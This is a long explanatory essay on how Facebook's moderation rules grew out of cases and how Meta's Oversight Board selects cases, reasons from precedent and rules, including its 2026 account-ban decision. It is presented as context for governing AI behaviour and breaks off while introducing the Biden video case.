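# Platform Oversight Boards and Content Moderation as Precedent Systems, and What They Suggest for Governing AI Behaviour

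## Content moderation, precedent, and how platform rules first grew out of cases

Content moderation is how a platform such as Facebook or YouTube decides whether to leave a user's post up, remove it, add a warning or show it to fewer people, and whether to let the user keep the account. Every large platform has written rules for this. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until 2021, publishes its rules as the Community Standards. Since 2020 the Oversight Board, a separate body that Meta created and funds through a trust, has reviewed a small number of Meta's decisions one at a time. It publishes reasons for its rulings and looks to earlier rulings when deciding later ones, much as judges do in England or the United States.

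Companies that build AI systems publish general documents about how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and then run into situations the drafters had not imagined. Platforms have had the same problem since the late 2000s, and they have left a long record of what they tried.

### The path of one post

In October 2020 a woman in Brazil posted a series of photographs on Instagram as part of an international breast cancer campaign. The photographs showed symptoms of the disease, including on nipples, and a text in Portuguese explained them. Instagram's automated system could not interpret the Portuguese and removed the post.

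Platforms screen a photograph automatically before anyone else can see it. The fullest description of this process comes from *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020) by Kate Klonick, a law professor who observed the Facebook team that built the board. She took no money from the company and signed no non-disclosure agreement, though she suspected that Facebook let her in partly to win over elite opinion. Klonick explains that most screening software compares the upload with a database of material the platform already knows to be illegal or forbidden. For child abuse images, engineers convert each known picture to greyscale, lay a grid over it and give every square a number. The resulting signature, called a hash, still identifies the picture after someone has altered it.

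Matching could not have caught the Brazilian photographs because they were new. Software has to classify new material from the post itself, and its success depends heavily on the type of violation. Of the content Facebook acted on in the third quarter of 2019, it found 98.4 per cent of the nudity and sexual content before any user complained, compared with 80.2 per cent of the hate speech and 16.1 per cent of the bullying and harassment. A nipple is visible in the image itself, but bullying depends on the relationship between two people, which a post seldom shows.

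Users report posts that the software misses, along with many that break no rule and are only part of a quarrel. Facebook removes details that identify the user from a reported post and puts it in a queue for a moderator, either an employee or a contractor in a call centre, who checks it against the rules. The post stays up in the meantime. If the moderator removes it, the person who posted it gets a notice that it broke the Community Standards. Otherwise, they never learn that anyone reported it. According to former staff, in the mid-2010s Facebook often gave the same post to several front-line moderators and passed it to a more senior one if they disagreed. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters decided the cases that were still unclear.

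The next step is an appeal. Until 2018, Facebook heard appeals only about suspended accounts and removed pages, so someone who lost a post by mistake needed help from a friend at the company, a campaign group or a journalist. The Brazilian woman was able to appeal, and her case went further than almost all others do.

Between April and September 2019 Facebook removed 4.28 billion pieces of content, excluding fake accounts, or about 23 million a day. Users appealed 40.9 million of these removals, fewer than one in a hundred, and Facebook restored 10.1 million posts, about a quarter of those appealed. That quarter is not a measure of the overall error rate, because users chose which removals to appeal. Facebook restored after appeal about 3 per cent of all the nudity it had removed, the highest share of any category, compared with 0.19 per cent of the spam. Its software detects nudity reliably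 but has no comparable way to determine the purpose of the nudity.

### What a precedent is

Nobody can argue 23 million decisions a day from first principles, so a platform needs a way to treat each new post like similar earlier ones. Courts have the same need on a much smaller scale, and their oldest tool for meeting it is precedent, an earlier decision that guides or binds the decision in a later, similar case. In common-law countries, mainly England and its former colonies, judges have built whole fields of law this way without waiting for legislation. A line of American cases about hurtful speech shows how precedent works, and Facebook's staff later ran into several of the same difficulties.

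In 1960 L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the *New York Times* for defamation. The Supreme Court decided against him in 1964. It ruled that a public official cannot win damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That rule was the holding, the part of the judgment on which the result rested and which later courts have to follow. In 1988 the Court decided the preacher Jerry Falwell's suit against *Hustler* magazine over a parody. What remained of his case was a claim for emotional distress, which the 1964 rule did not strictly cover. The justices reasoned by analogy. The earlier rule was meant to let people criticise the powerful and the prominent without fear of ruin, and the justices found that the new claim threatened such criticism in the same way, so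 they extended the protection to cover it.

In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the father of a soldier killed in Iraq sued over a protest near his son's funeral, where members of the Westboro Baptist Church carried signs thanking God for dead soldiers. His lawyers tried to distinguish the earlier cases, which means showing that the facts differed enough that those cases should not apply. They argued that Falwell was famous, while the father was a private man who had done nothing to attract attention. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the question was whether the speech concerned public matters, and found that it did. It also observed that two of the signs might have been aimed at the Snyder family in particular, but it left open whether that would change anything, since the protest as a whole addressed wider issues. Lawyers call an observation that the result does not depend on *obiter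 dictum*, a remark in passing. Later judges may find it instructive but are free to ignore it.

Precedents also differ in force. A US Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution binds every lower court in the country. A ruling from a neighbouring state or a foreign court is only persuasive, which means a judge ought to weigh it but may depart from it for good reason. An opinion that fails to attract a majority is also only persuasive. In 1971 a group of justices wanted to extend Sullivan's rule to all reporting on matters of general interest, whoever the subject was. Three years later, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, a majority declined to follow them, and Justice Lewis Powell objected to letting judges decide case by case which publications were of general interest.

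Precedent in courts rests on the authority of the state. A constitution or statute gives a court its jurisdiction, higher courts reverse lower ones that disobey, and officials carry out the judgment. A private body can copy the method by deciding individual disputes, recording its reasons and consulting them in later cases, but it has none of this state backing. Its past decisions carry only the weight that its founding documents and its sponsor's promises give them. This is why rule-building of this kind by a body that is not a court is usually called "quasi-common-law".

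### From a gut feeling to a rulebook

Facebook had been making rules out of cases for about a decade before it had an oversight board. In the early years its moderators worked from a single page of things to delete. Dave Willner, who wrote the company's first detailed guidelines in 2009, recalled that the page listed items like Hitler and naked people without explaining why. His wife Charlotte, who had started a year before him, recalled that training amounted to removing whatever made you feel bad.

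Legal theorists would call that a standard, like "don't drive too fast," as opposed to a rule, like a speed limit of sixty-five miles an hour. A standard lets people fit their judgment to the facts, but two people will apply it differently. A rule is predictable and easy to apply, but sometimes gives a plainly bad answer. Facebook could manage with a standard while its users and moderators were mostly American college students. Then its users spread across the world, and starting in 2009 and 2010 the company added moderators in Dublin and Hyderabad. Willner argued for change on the grounds that forty people told to delete racist speech will not agree on what is racist.

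Willner worked out the logic implicit in the existing page and his own experience, and wrote it down as instructions about things a moderator could see in the post. The first draft ran to about 15,000 words. Jud Hoffman, who managed global policy, joined him in turning it into an operating manual, which had grown past eighty pages by 2018. Willner compared the work to technical writing, because you can tell people to delete photographs of orange hats but not photographs of ugly clothes. Art gave him particular trouble, since no visible property of an image makes it art, and it entered the manual only as an exception to bans on other things, such as nudity.

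For threats, for example, Hoffman's team listed four details (time, place, method and target) and had moderators treat a threat as credible if it contained three of them. A version of the manual that leaked from oDesk, a contractor, gave worked examples of the test. A post about stabbing a named woman at a frat party included a method, a target and a place, so moderators were to escalate it. A post about blowing up the planet on New Year's Eve did not count, because the threat also had to be possible to carry out.

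Around 2010, Facebook gave a new team in India a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual, ending with a catch-all standard to take down anything else that felt pornographic. Hoffman recalled that wrong decisions rose sharply within a day or two, as the team began removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. This is one manager's memory of one episode, though it fits the reason the company gave for preferring rules. Much of the early history likewise relies on interviews with the people who wrote the rules and on leaked manuals that only approximate Facebook's own text.

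Platforms kept revising their rules in response to new cases. In 2007, YouTube moderators removed a video of a man being beaten because it was violent and had no title. They then learned that he was an Egyptian protester and that the video was evidence of a human rights abuse. Nicole Wong, the lawyer responsible for such decisions, had it restored, and her team added another exception to the rule against violence. Facebook worked in much the same way. Hoffman said that moderators met something new every day and that the difficulty was to respond quickly without reversing course every week. Judges respect precedent for nearly the same reason. After his team settled a question, it sent moderators an updated manual with a list of changes at the front, covering matters such as caricatures of protected groups and how to tell the flag of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, from the flag of Kurdistan.

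Common-law judges reason from earlier decisions, but Facebook's moderators worked from a rule and some examples, which other people had distilled from cases the moderators never saw. *Facebook v. Sullivan* (Kadri and Klonick, 2019) calls the system "somewhat like" a common-law one because Facebook kept adapting its rules to new facts, outside criticism and shifting norms. The paper's list of causes also includes interventions by senior management, which is where the system least resembles common law. A code that a company amends whenever a case embarrasses it may be sensible, but it is closer to a staff handbook than to case law.

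### Public figures and newsworthy pictures

Two doctrines from the American courts did enter the handbook, both through hard cases. In 2009 campaigners were pressing Facebook to protect children from online bullying. Willner's team could not use the academic definition of bullying, which is repeated abuse by a stronger party against a weaker one, because a moderator looking at a single post can see neither the repetition nor the difference in power. Facebook therefore decided that, by default, it would take down a post without further proof if a user reported it as bullying and said it was about them.

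That default would have let a president have his critics' posts deleted, so Hoffman's team made an exception for public figures. Hoffman denied borrowing the exception from the Supreme Court, but his justification, that people must be able to discuss those whose actions affect them, is close to the Court's reasoning in New York Times v. Sullivan. The team then needed a test that a moderator could apply in seconds, and it chose a Google News search. If the name of the person who complained appeared in the results, the moderator treated that person as a public figure and left the post up.

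The test gave consistent results but ignored the distinctions that had occupied the courts. A search result could not show whether someone had sought attention or been caught in a disaster, or whether the story was true. Willner recalled the trouble over Casey Anthony, whom a jury acquitted of murdering her daughter while much of the American public remained sure of her guilt. He also recalled *Rolling Stone*'s account of a rape at the University of Virginia, which the magazine later retracted. Facebook had at first protected the woman at the centre of that story, and could not say when she should have lost the protection as the account was discredited. Judging newsworthiness properly at the time, he said, "literally calls for time travel". The company kept the crude test because it saw no alternative that thousands of moderators would apply alike.

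Facebook loosened the rule in 2018, giving public figures some protection against the most extreme attacks, such as calls for their death, and against some abuse posted on their own pages. It still used Google News searches to identify public figures, but it now also counted elected officials, people employed by news organisations and people with hundreds of thousands of followers, regardless of the search results.

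Willner and Hoffman had deliberately written no general exception for newsworthy content. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users began sharing a photograph of a man being wheeled away with one leg torn open below the knee. One version was cropped above the wound, another showed it at a distance, and a third showed the bone. The team's shorthand for forbidden gore was "insides on the outside", so it removed the third version, although news outlets had published all three. Policy executives disagreed and restored the posts because they were newsworthy. One member of the team objected that an image that met the rule's definition of gore was still gore, even if the event had happened in Boston.

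In legal terms, the executives had given a result without a holding. Anyone applying the Boston decision to the next picture could not tell whether the image had stayed up because the event was important, because the press had already printed it, or, as some staff feared, because Americans cared about it. These reasons lead to different decisions in later cases. If the image stayed up because the press had already printed it, Facebook should also have left up a picture that it took down three years later.

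That picture was "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running naked from a napalm attack. In September 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted it, and Facebook removed it and suspended his account. Facebook had made other one-off exceptions since Boston, but none had become a rule. But Egeland was well known, and the newspaper *Aftenposten* printed an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, on its front page. Within hours Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, conceded that the company had made a mistake. In October Facebook announced that it would allow more material that people found newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if it broke the rules.

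The exception that grew from this applies to all the Community Standards, and a response to Klonick's work published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes it as a kind of "all-purpose free speech safety valve". Facebook staff, not an algorithm, weigh each claim separately, setting the value of "voice", the company's word for free expression, against the risk of harm. Occasionally a series of these decisions led to a general rule. Facebook used to remove nudity at public protests, but staff began to allow it as newsworthy, and the company then changed its policy across the platform. This is precedent, or close to it, but Kadri and Klonick could not establish how a single judgment became policy or who made that decision. Justice Powell's objection in *Gertz* to judges deciding ad hoc what is of general interest applies with more force here, because a judge has to sign the opinion.

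### What the case-built rules lacked

Facebook did not publish the reasons for its moderation decisions. Until April 2018 it published only its vaguer public standards, not the detailed rules, and when it released those rules it left out the cases that had shaped them. Following or distinguishing a precedent requires knowing which facts decided it, and outsiders could only guess at those from the outcomes. Moderators were in much the same position.

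Facebook's process also lacked opposing parties. In a lawsuit, each side presents its facts and challenges the other's, and the judge has to answer both. On Facebook, a person reported a post by filling in a form, and the person who had posted it might hear nothing. In Kadri and Klonick's account, only policy staff and executives took part in the Boston decision. Egeland got a hearing of sorts, but only through a newspaper's front page. Klonick concludes that under this system, the supposedly democratic internet reproduced the power that people already had offline.

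Facebook controlled every stage of the process. Klonick's 2018 essay *Facebook v. Sullivan*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the company as regulator, adjudicator and publisher at once from a user's point of view. The people who wrote the rule against gore could also apply it, and their superiors could suspend it temporarily. Outsiders such as governments, campaign groups and especially the press influenced the company, but only as customers and critics do, with no right to an answer.

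Facebook had grounds for not giving reasons and a hearing for every removal. Nobody could have written an opinion for each of millions of removals, and a rule that moderators in Hyderabad and Dublin apply identically provides a form of fairness that a case-by-case tribunal would struggle to match. But Facebook could have given reasons much earlier in the few cases that changed the rules.

### The founding of the Oversight Board

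Several people arrived at the idea of an outside tribunal at about the same time. In January 2018 Noah Feldman, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, wrote a short memo proposing a "Supreme Court" for Facebook and gave it to Sandberg, a close friend, who passed it to Zuckerberg. Meanwhile, a group of academics and civil-liberties organisations was drafting the Santa Clara Principles, which asked platforms for timely appeals and, in the longer term, independent external review. According to Klonick, the company was already working on something similar. In a podcast interview that April, Zuckerberg imagined a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", whose members would not work for Facebook and would make the final judgment on acceptable speech. Lawyers have argued over the comparison since. By then the company had faced disputes over foreign interference in the 2016 election, the Cambridge Analytica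 data scandal and its part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and it had strong reasons to share the responsibility. In November Zuckerberg announced that the body would exist within a year.

Facebook circulated a draft charter for its Oversight Board in January 2019, consulted widely, and published the final text that September. The charter gives the Board's earlier decisions persuasive weight in similar later cases. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Board's work and named the first twenty members in May 2020. The Board opened for cases on 22 October. On 28 January 2021 it issued its first five rulings and overturned Facebook in four. One of the four concerned breast cancer photographs that Facebook had removed. Facebook had since restored them and asked the Board to drop the case as moot, but the Board ruled anyway, reasoning that the question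 mattered beyond the one post.

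## How a disputed post becomes an Oversight Board case

Three documents describe how a complaint becomes a ruling. The charter (Oversight Board, 2023) defines the Board's powers. The bylaws (Oversight Board, June 2025) set out the procedure, and the charter prevails where the two conflict. The *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (Oversight Board, 2024) has the most detail on the daily work of members and staff, but it is not binding, and the newer bylaws have superseded some of its deadlines.

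### From appeal to shortlist

Both the person who posted something and anyone who reported it can appeal to the Board once they have used up Meta's own appeals. If the post is eligible, Meta issues a reference number, and the user has 15 days from Meta's final decision to submit the case on the Board's website. Users need an active Facebook or Instagram account to submit a case, which excludes anyone whose only account Meta has disabled. On the form, users can explain why they think Meta was wrong and how its decision could affect other people, so they can present the post as an example of a wider problem as well as a personal grievance. If the Board turns down a case, the user gets a notice and cannot submit it again.

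Meta can also refer cases. They must be significant, meaning the consequences are severe, large in scale or important for public debate. They must also be difficult, with strong arguments both for removing the post and for leaving it up. The Board can refuse them.

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, about 1,500 a day and a third more than the year before, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). Staff filter the appeals in a database using criteria set by the Board and its case selection committee, then read the remaining appeals and draw up a longlist. The committee, a rotating group of at least three members led by a co-chair, cuts the longlist to a shortlist.

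The shortlist then goes to Meta, which can remove cases that are ineligible under the bylaws, mainly those where a ruling could expose the company or the Board's members to prosecution or government action. Meta decides whether a case is ineligible, but it must tell the Board which criterion it relies on and why. The Board's staff keep statistics on the exclusions.

For each remaining case, staff complete the file and add two notes. One lists earlier Board rulings that have "set precedent" for the case, and the other records any change Meta has made to the relevant rule since it acted on the post. The committee can therefore see whether the Board has already answered the question before agreeing to hear the case, whereas in a court the parties usually raise precedent in their arguments, after the case has begun. The bylaws list precedential impact as an example of a selection criterion, and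 a committee looking for it has reason to prefer questions that the Board has not answered. Over the years, this would tend to spread the rulings across many questions and give the Board few chances to test a ruling against slightly different facts.

The committee tries to choose cases by consensus but needs only a majority, and a majority of the full Board can overrule it. The committee has up to 90 days from the appeal or referral to choose a case. The Board then aims to publish a standard decision within 90 days of announcing the case, so a user may wait six months for an answer.

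### The panel and its file

Staff assign a standard case to a panel of five members, chosen at random from those available, except that at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. The bylaws divide the world into only seven regions, so the regional member may not know the country or its language. The panel can get that knowledge by consulting outside linguists and academics, commissioning research and inviting public comments.

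Meta has to supply the post, basic information about the user, the history of its own decisions and its policy reasons for them. The user may send a statement. Panels can ask for more, such as how many people saw the post or examples of similar posts. Meta may decline if it judges that the panel does not reasonably need the information, that providing it is not technically possible, or that legal privilege, privacy or safety prevents disclosure. A refusal to supply similar posts would most reduce a ruling's value as precedent, because without them the panel cannot tell whether the disputed post is typical.

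The panel deliberates in private, and all five members must take part and vote. They aim for consensus, but a majority is enough. Their draft contains a ruling on the post, the reasons for it, any recommendations to Meta, and any concurring or dissenting views. All Board members can then comment on the draft, and a majority of them can send the case to a new panel. Meta has about three days to check the text for personal information but may not change the substance.

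The Board publishes its decisions without naming the five panel members or any dissenters, to protect members' safety and, under the charter, their independent judgment. Readers of court rulings can follow a judge from case to case and work out whether a new direction comes from judges changing their minds or from different judges hearing the case. Readers of the Board's rulings know who its members are, but cannot tell who decided a case or who disagreed unless a member's views are recognizable in the text.

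### Three kinds of ruling

Meta must carry out all three types of decision listed in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. This section has so far mostly described the path of a standard decision. Standard decisions contain the fullest reasoning, go before the whole Board, and usually include recommendations. When members or outsiders speak of the Board's case law, they mostly mean these rulings.

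Expedited decisions deal with posts that could have urgent consequences offline. The co-chairs decide whether to accept Meta's request for one, the panel has at most 30 days, and the full Board does not vote. The Board may shorten the time the user has to send a statement, or decide without one. The charter does not distinguish between expedited and standard rulings in their weight as precedent, so a panel of five working to a short deadline can set a precedent that the rest of the Board has not approved.

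If Meta reviews a post the committee has selected, concludes that it made a mistake and reverses its decision, the committee may ask a panel for a short analysis of what went wrong, called a summary decision. The full Board does not vote on summary decisions, and the Board states in them that they have no precedential value. They serve as a public record of errors. *Slurs in Positive Context*, a summary decision from 2026, covers five posts that Meta had removed even though the users had applied the slurs to themselves or used them in a positive way.

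Litigants who expect to return to court often settle cases they fear losing, to avoid a ruling that will be used against them later. Meta's power to reverse itself is similar but weaker, because the committee may still send a conceded case to a full panel, as the Board did with the breast cancer photographs.

Each post gets its own docket number, so a decision that covers several posts may have several numbers. The number 2026-036-IG-UA, one of five in the slurs decision, gives the year, the serial number, the platform (Instagram) and how the case reached the Board (a user appeal). Numbers for cases referred by Meta end in MR. The Board also publishes policy advisory opinions, in which it answers a general question from Meta without ruling on a post. The Board can decline to answer, and Meta does not have to follow the opinion.

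In 2024 the Board published 32 standard decisions, 2 expedited decisions, both on the crisis after Venezuela's election, and 31 summary decisions, along with one policy advisory opinion. The 65 decisions amount to about one for every 8,600 of the year's more than half a million appeals. Only the 34 standard and expedited decisions could serve as precedents, or about one for every 16,400 appeals. Both ratios are approximate, because some decisions concerned appeals from the previous year and one decision can cover several posts.

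### What selection does to the case law

Under the charter, the Board should look for cases with "the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies". It has also chosen cases by theme. In 2024 its co-chairs focused on elections and selected cases on voter fraud, misinformation and political satire. But 22.3 per cent of users' appeals to restore a post that year concerned bullying and harassment, and 17.7 per cent concerned adult nudity and sexual activity.

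The Board can hear few cases, so it makes sense for it to choose hard ones, as supreme courts do. But these cases can't be used to estimate how often Meta gets things wrong, because only some users appeal, and the committee then looks through their appeals for posts that raise a larger question. A high rate of overturned decisions could mean that Meta errs often, or that the committee is good at finding its errors.

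A supreme court sits above lower courts that hear ordinary disputes and, in many systems, publish their reasons, so a lawyer can see how a doctrine works in routine cases as well as borderline ones. Below the Board there are only Meta's own decisions, and Meta does not publish reasoned opinions on those. The Board's rulings therefore clarify some borderline applications of a rule but leave most routine ones unexplained. Summary decisions help a little, since many concern plain mistakes, but they have no precedential value.

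Some subjects never reach the committee. The bylaws exclude spam, private messages, and posts on Facebook's marketplace, dating service and fundraisers, as well as everything on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's direct messages. The Board therefore has no cases on what people send one another in private. It also cannot review decisions about intellectual property or decisions Meta takes because the law requires them.

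The exclusion for legal risk covers three situations. In the first, Meta has already blocked the post after a valid report that it was illegal, without finding a breach of the Community Standards. In the second, the post is a crime in a country connected with it, and a ruling to allow it could lead to prosecution of Meta, its employees or the Board's members and staff. In the third, the post is unlawful in such a country, and allowing it could bring "adverse governmental action". The exclusion is reasonable because nobody should have to risk prison for a ruling on a Facebook post. But it is likely to remove most cases from countries whose governments punish platforms for what users say, where users may have the strongest complaints. The Board's staff keep statistics on exclusions, which would help outsiders judge how often this happens if they included the country and subject of each case.

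The Board's remedies are also limited. It can order Meta to allow or remove a post, or to keep or lift a designation such as a warning screen for graphic violence, but it can only give advice on how widely Meta's software recommends a post. After consulting the Board, Meta can propose changes to the list of what users may appeal, but the trustees who oversee the Board's budget must approve them. Two-thirds of the Board's members would have to agree before Meta could take back an authority that Article 2 of the bylaws already gives the Board.

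### The first ruling on a permanent ban

Losing an account usually harms a user more than losing a post, but the Board could do little about account removals in its first five years. It had ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the company referred the case, but it had never reviewed a permanent ban. Board member Paolo Carozza said in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* that the Board and Meta had been discussing the question for well over a year. Meta would refer a test case in January, and the Board would use it to work out how to handle others.

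The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta permanently disabled in 2025. Meta sent the Board five of the account's posts. Two showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third made a sexual accusation against her without evidence. The fourth attacked politicians with an anti-gay slur, and the fifth showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) records that the Board took the case on 20 January 2026. The Board published its ruling on 4 June, 135 days later and well past its usual target.

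The panel first found that the bullseye posts were threats to shoot the journalist, which Meta's rules forbid. Meta's Violence and Incitement policy allows the company to disable accounts where there is "a genuine risk of physical harm". The panel then considered whether a permanent ban was proportionate, weighing the severity of the threats against the user's interest in speaking and the public's interest in hearing him.

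The panel reasoned largely from earlier rulings. In a case about a human rights defender in Peru, the Board had approved the removal of a similar visual threat. In two others, about the Japanese prime minister and an Iranian protest slogan, it had protected threatening words because they were rhetorical. The panel distinguished both because it saw nothing figurative in a bullseye on a journalist's face. The Board's rulings on Trump and on Cambodia's prime minister had warned against using newsworthiness to keep politicians' threats online, and a user who held no office had an even weaker claim to it. The panel counted his large following against him because it made violence by someone else more likely and did not make his posts more newsworthy.

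The panel also gave weight to his record but did not treat it as decisive. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, without stopping him. The panel concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist, and that Meta had also been right to remove the other three posts.

The Board agreed with this result but criticised almost everything about how Meta had reached it. The company acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know, and only on the second attempt. The ten restrictions had only stopped the user from broadcasting live, a feature limited to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, many of which never use it. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts, so it had no penalty between these restrictions and a permanent ban. Its public pages gave different thresholds for a 30-day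 restriction, five strikes on one and ten on another. Reviewers had only vague factors, such as "user behavior and recent activity", for deciding whether a violation was "egregious" enough for an immediate ban. The Board asked for a more detailed framework that would still leave room for judgment, much the same compromise between rules and standards that Facebook's first policy staff had looked for.

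The ruling has some gaps as a precedent. The journalist supplied part of the evidence that the threats were credible, and the Board withheld some of it for her safety, so readers cannot know everything the panel relied on when it found the danger imminent. The Board also called the case a pilot and, instead of making formal recommendations, offered principles on notice, reasons and appeals for social media companies in general.

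The choice of case is a larger difficulty. More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms, and most came from people who said that Meta had banned them by mistake or without explanation. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others described automated decisions with no working appeal. These commenters wanted to know what Meta must show before it permanently disables an account whose owner may have done nothing wrong. The account in the test case belonged to a man who had threatened a journalist with death, and almost any tribunal would have upheld the ban. The Board insisted that the ruling was no "blanket endorsement" of Meta's approach, but it offered only principles, and no holding, on the commenters' question. The commenters could not bring their own cases, because the charter and bylaws gave the Board no authority to hear them.

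The second account case, which the Oversight Board announced on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), is more borderline. In February 2026 Meta disabled an Instagram account that had posted nothing beyond its profile picture, a photograph of leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. The account's name included a racial slur. The panel must decide when a name and a picture are enough to show what an account is for. The docket number ends in UA, for user appeal, but the Board says the user never appealed and Meta referred the case. For now, Meta decides through its referrals which questions about banned accounts the Board can answer.

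## How the Board reasons from its earlier decisions, and how consistent the results are

Under the Oversight Board's charter, all earlier decisions have "precedential value", and later panels should treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, the policies or "other factors" are "substantially similar". Applying this rule, the panel in the account-ban case weighed five earlier rulings before it agreed that a man who had put a bullseye on a journalist's face should lose his account.

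### Persuasive, and only for the Board

Under the charter, earlier rulings are "highly persuasive" but not binding. A panel that thinks an earlier ruling was wrong may decide the other way. The charter does not require the panel to explain why, and it has no procedure for overruling a decision. A ruling that most members no longer agreed with would stay in the public database alongside the one that contradicted it.

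The test of similarity is loose too. The charter joins its conditions with "or", so a ruling can serve as a precedent if it applied the same policy to quite different facts, and a panel could fit almost anything under "other factors". In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer would attack a far-fetched comparison, but the Board's procedure includes no hearing where the user or Meta could do that. The closest thing to a check is that drafts circulate in standard cases, so members who sat on the earlier panel can object that a new draft misreads their ruling.

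Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the disputed post and consider whether it can feasibly do the same with identical posts in a parallel context. It has no duty to follow the Board's reasoning, so in the next similar dispute it may repeat an argument the Board has just rejected. If Meta is unsure what a ruling means, it can ask the Board to clarify it in a policy advisory opinion.

Precedent is still useful to a body this weak. While designing the Board, Facebook commissioned a report from a constitutional lawyer and its own head of product policy. They wrote that the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states and depends on national courts to apply its judgments, uses precedent to gain legitimacy in place of the coercive power it lacks. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, by the law professors Laurence Helfer and Molly Land, recounts this and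 argues that the Board resembles an international human rights tribunal more than a national supreme court. On that view, inconsistency harms the Board more than it harms an ordinary court. An ordinary court's judgments can be enforced even when they are confused, but the Board can influence Meta's next decision only by giving sound reasons.

### Three layers of analysis

A full decision sets out the facts, the user's statement, Meta's explanation and any outside comments, followed by the Board's own analysis. Barata reviewed the first 28 rulings in *The Decisions of the Oversight Board* and found that the panel asks the same three questions in its analysis: whether Meta's decision fits the company's content policies, its stated values, and its human rights responsibilities.

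In the first layer, the panel works much like a judge interpreting a statute. It reads the public rule, and often the internal guidance behind it, and applies the wording to the post.

The second layer, Meta's values, has shrunk. These values are voice, which the company calls paramount, along with authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. The Board's early rulings gave them their own heading. By 2024 they could take up one sentence, and in two rulings from 2025 the Board said it would analyse them but included no section doing so. This is probably because the values conflict in nearly every hard case and Meta has not ranked them beyond putting voice first, so they seldom settle anything that the other layers leave open.

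The third layer is the human rights test, where most of the Board's doctrine has developed. Helfer and Land note that the first draft of the charter mentioned only the Community Standards and Meta's values. The final text added that the Board will pay particular attention to the effect of removing content "in light of human rights norms protecting free expression". The Board has gone beyond this wording by applying the same norms to labels and to posts that Meta left up.

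The test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that protects freedom of expression and sets conditions for restricting it. The treaty binds states, not companies, but the Board applies the test to Meta because of a commitment Meta made. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed voluntary principles on the human rights responsibilities of businesses, and in 2021 Meta adopted a corporate policy that commits it to them. The Board also quotes a UN expert's view that companies lack the obligations of governments but have so much influence on speech that they must consider the same questions.

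Those three questions are legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. Legality requires the rule to be public, clear enough for users to predict what will happen to a post, and precise enough to limit the discretion of whoever enforces it. Legitimate aim requires the restriction to serve a purpose that the treaty recognises, such as protecting the rights of others. Necessity and proportionality require the restriction to be capable of achieving its purpose, to be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and to place a burden on speech that is in proportion to the interest it protects. A November 2025 ruling on a video from the Philippines, discussed below, sets out the order in which the company should address this last question. The company should first look for a way to achieve the aim without burdening speech. If there is none, it should choose the least intrusive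 tool and then check whether that tool works.

Earlier rulings can enter at any layer, but most enter at the third, often as authority for a general proposition. The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) lists six earlier decisions that informed it, one of them a non-binding advisory opinion. None of the six was about manipulated media, the subject of the case, and the panel cited no earlier case as a reason for the result. It used the "Two Buttons" meme case for the importance of satire, and the Knin cartoon case from Croatia for the point that a company's responsibilities differ from a state's and that a company may therefore remove some content. From the advisory opinion on COVID-19 misinformation it took evidence, Meta's finding that labels lose their effect over time, possibly because people see too many of them.

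### How disagreement appears in a ruling

The charter allows but does not require a panel to include the reasons of members who disagreed. Unlike dissenting judges in the United States, Board members in the minority do not write their own opinions. Their views appear in the main text, in sentences that begin with "a minority" or "some Board Members".

Barata's two early examples show that the word "minority" covers different kinds of disagreement. In the 2021 "Two Buttons" case, the majority restored a meme about Turkey's position on the Armenian genocide as satire. The minority thought the user might be endorsing the statements in the meme and would have kept it down. In another 2021 case, about a Brazilian medical council's post calling lockdowns ineffective, every member agreed to leave the post up. They disagreed only about whether public authorities must check information on matters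 outside their formal duties.

In the Oversight Board's Biden ruling, members disagreed about whether the video could mislead an average viewer, whether the caption was abuse, and whether the post should come down. The ruling doesn't show how many members disagreed each time or whether they were the same people. It refers to a majority "of the Board", although five members wrote the decision and the rest only voted on it.

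Board rulings don't give vote counts, so it is hard to know how far to rely on them. An American lawyer who finds a precedent decided five to four knows that one retirement may be enough for it to be overturned, and can read the dissent for the argument that might win next time. A reader of a Board ruling sees the minority's argument only if the panel chose to include it. If a ruling mentions no minority, the panel may have been unanimous or may have left the objections out.

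### The Biden video

The Board's rulings on manipulated media best show how it reasons, because its panels keep returning to nearly the same question. The repetition is partly due to case selection, since the Board's focus on elections has led it to pick several cases on the subject.

In October 2022 President Joe Biden voted with his adult granddaughter, placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest at her direction, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted seven seconds of the footage, looped so that he seemed to touch her breast repeatedly, with a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta closed the report without reviewing it, and on appeal a reviewer left the post up. The post had about 30 views and no shares. The Board chose the case to examine the rule involved, and ruled in February 2024, nine months before the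 next presidential election.

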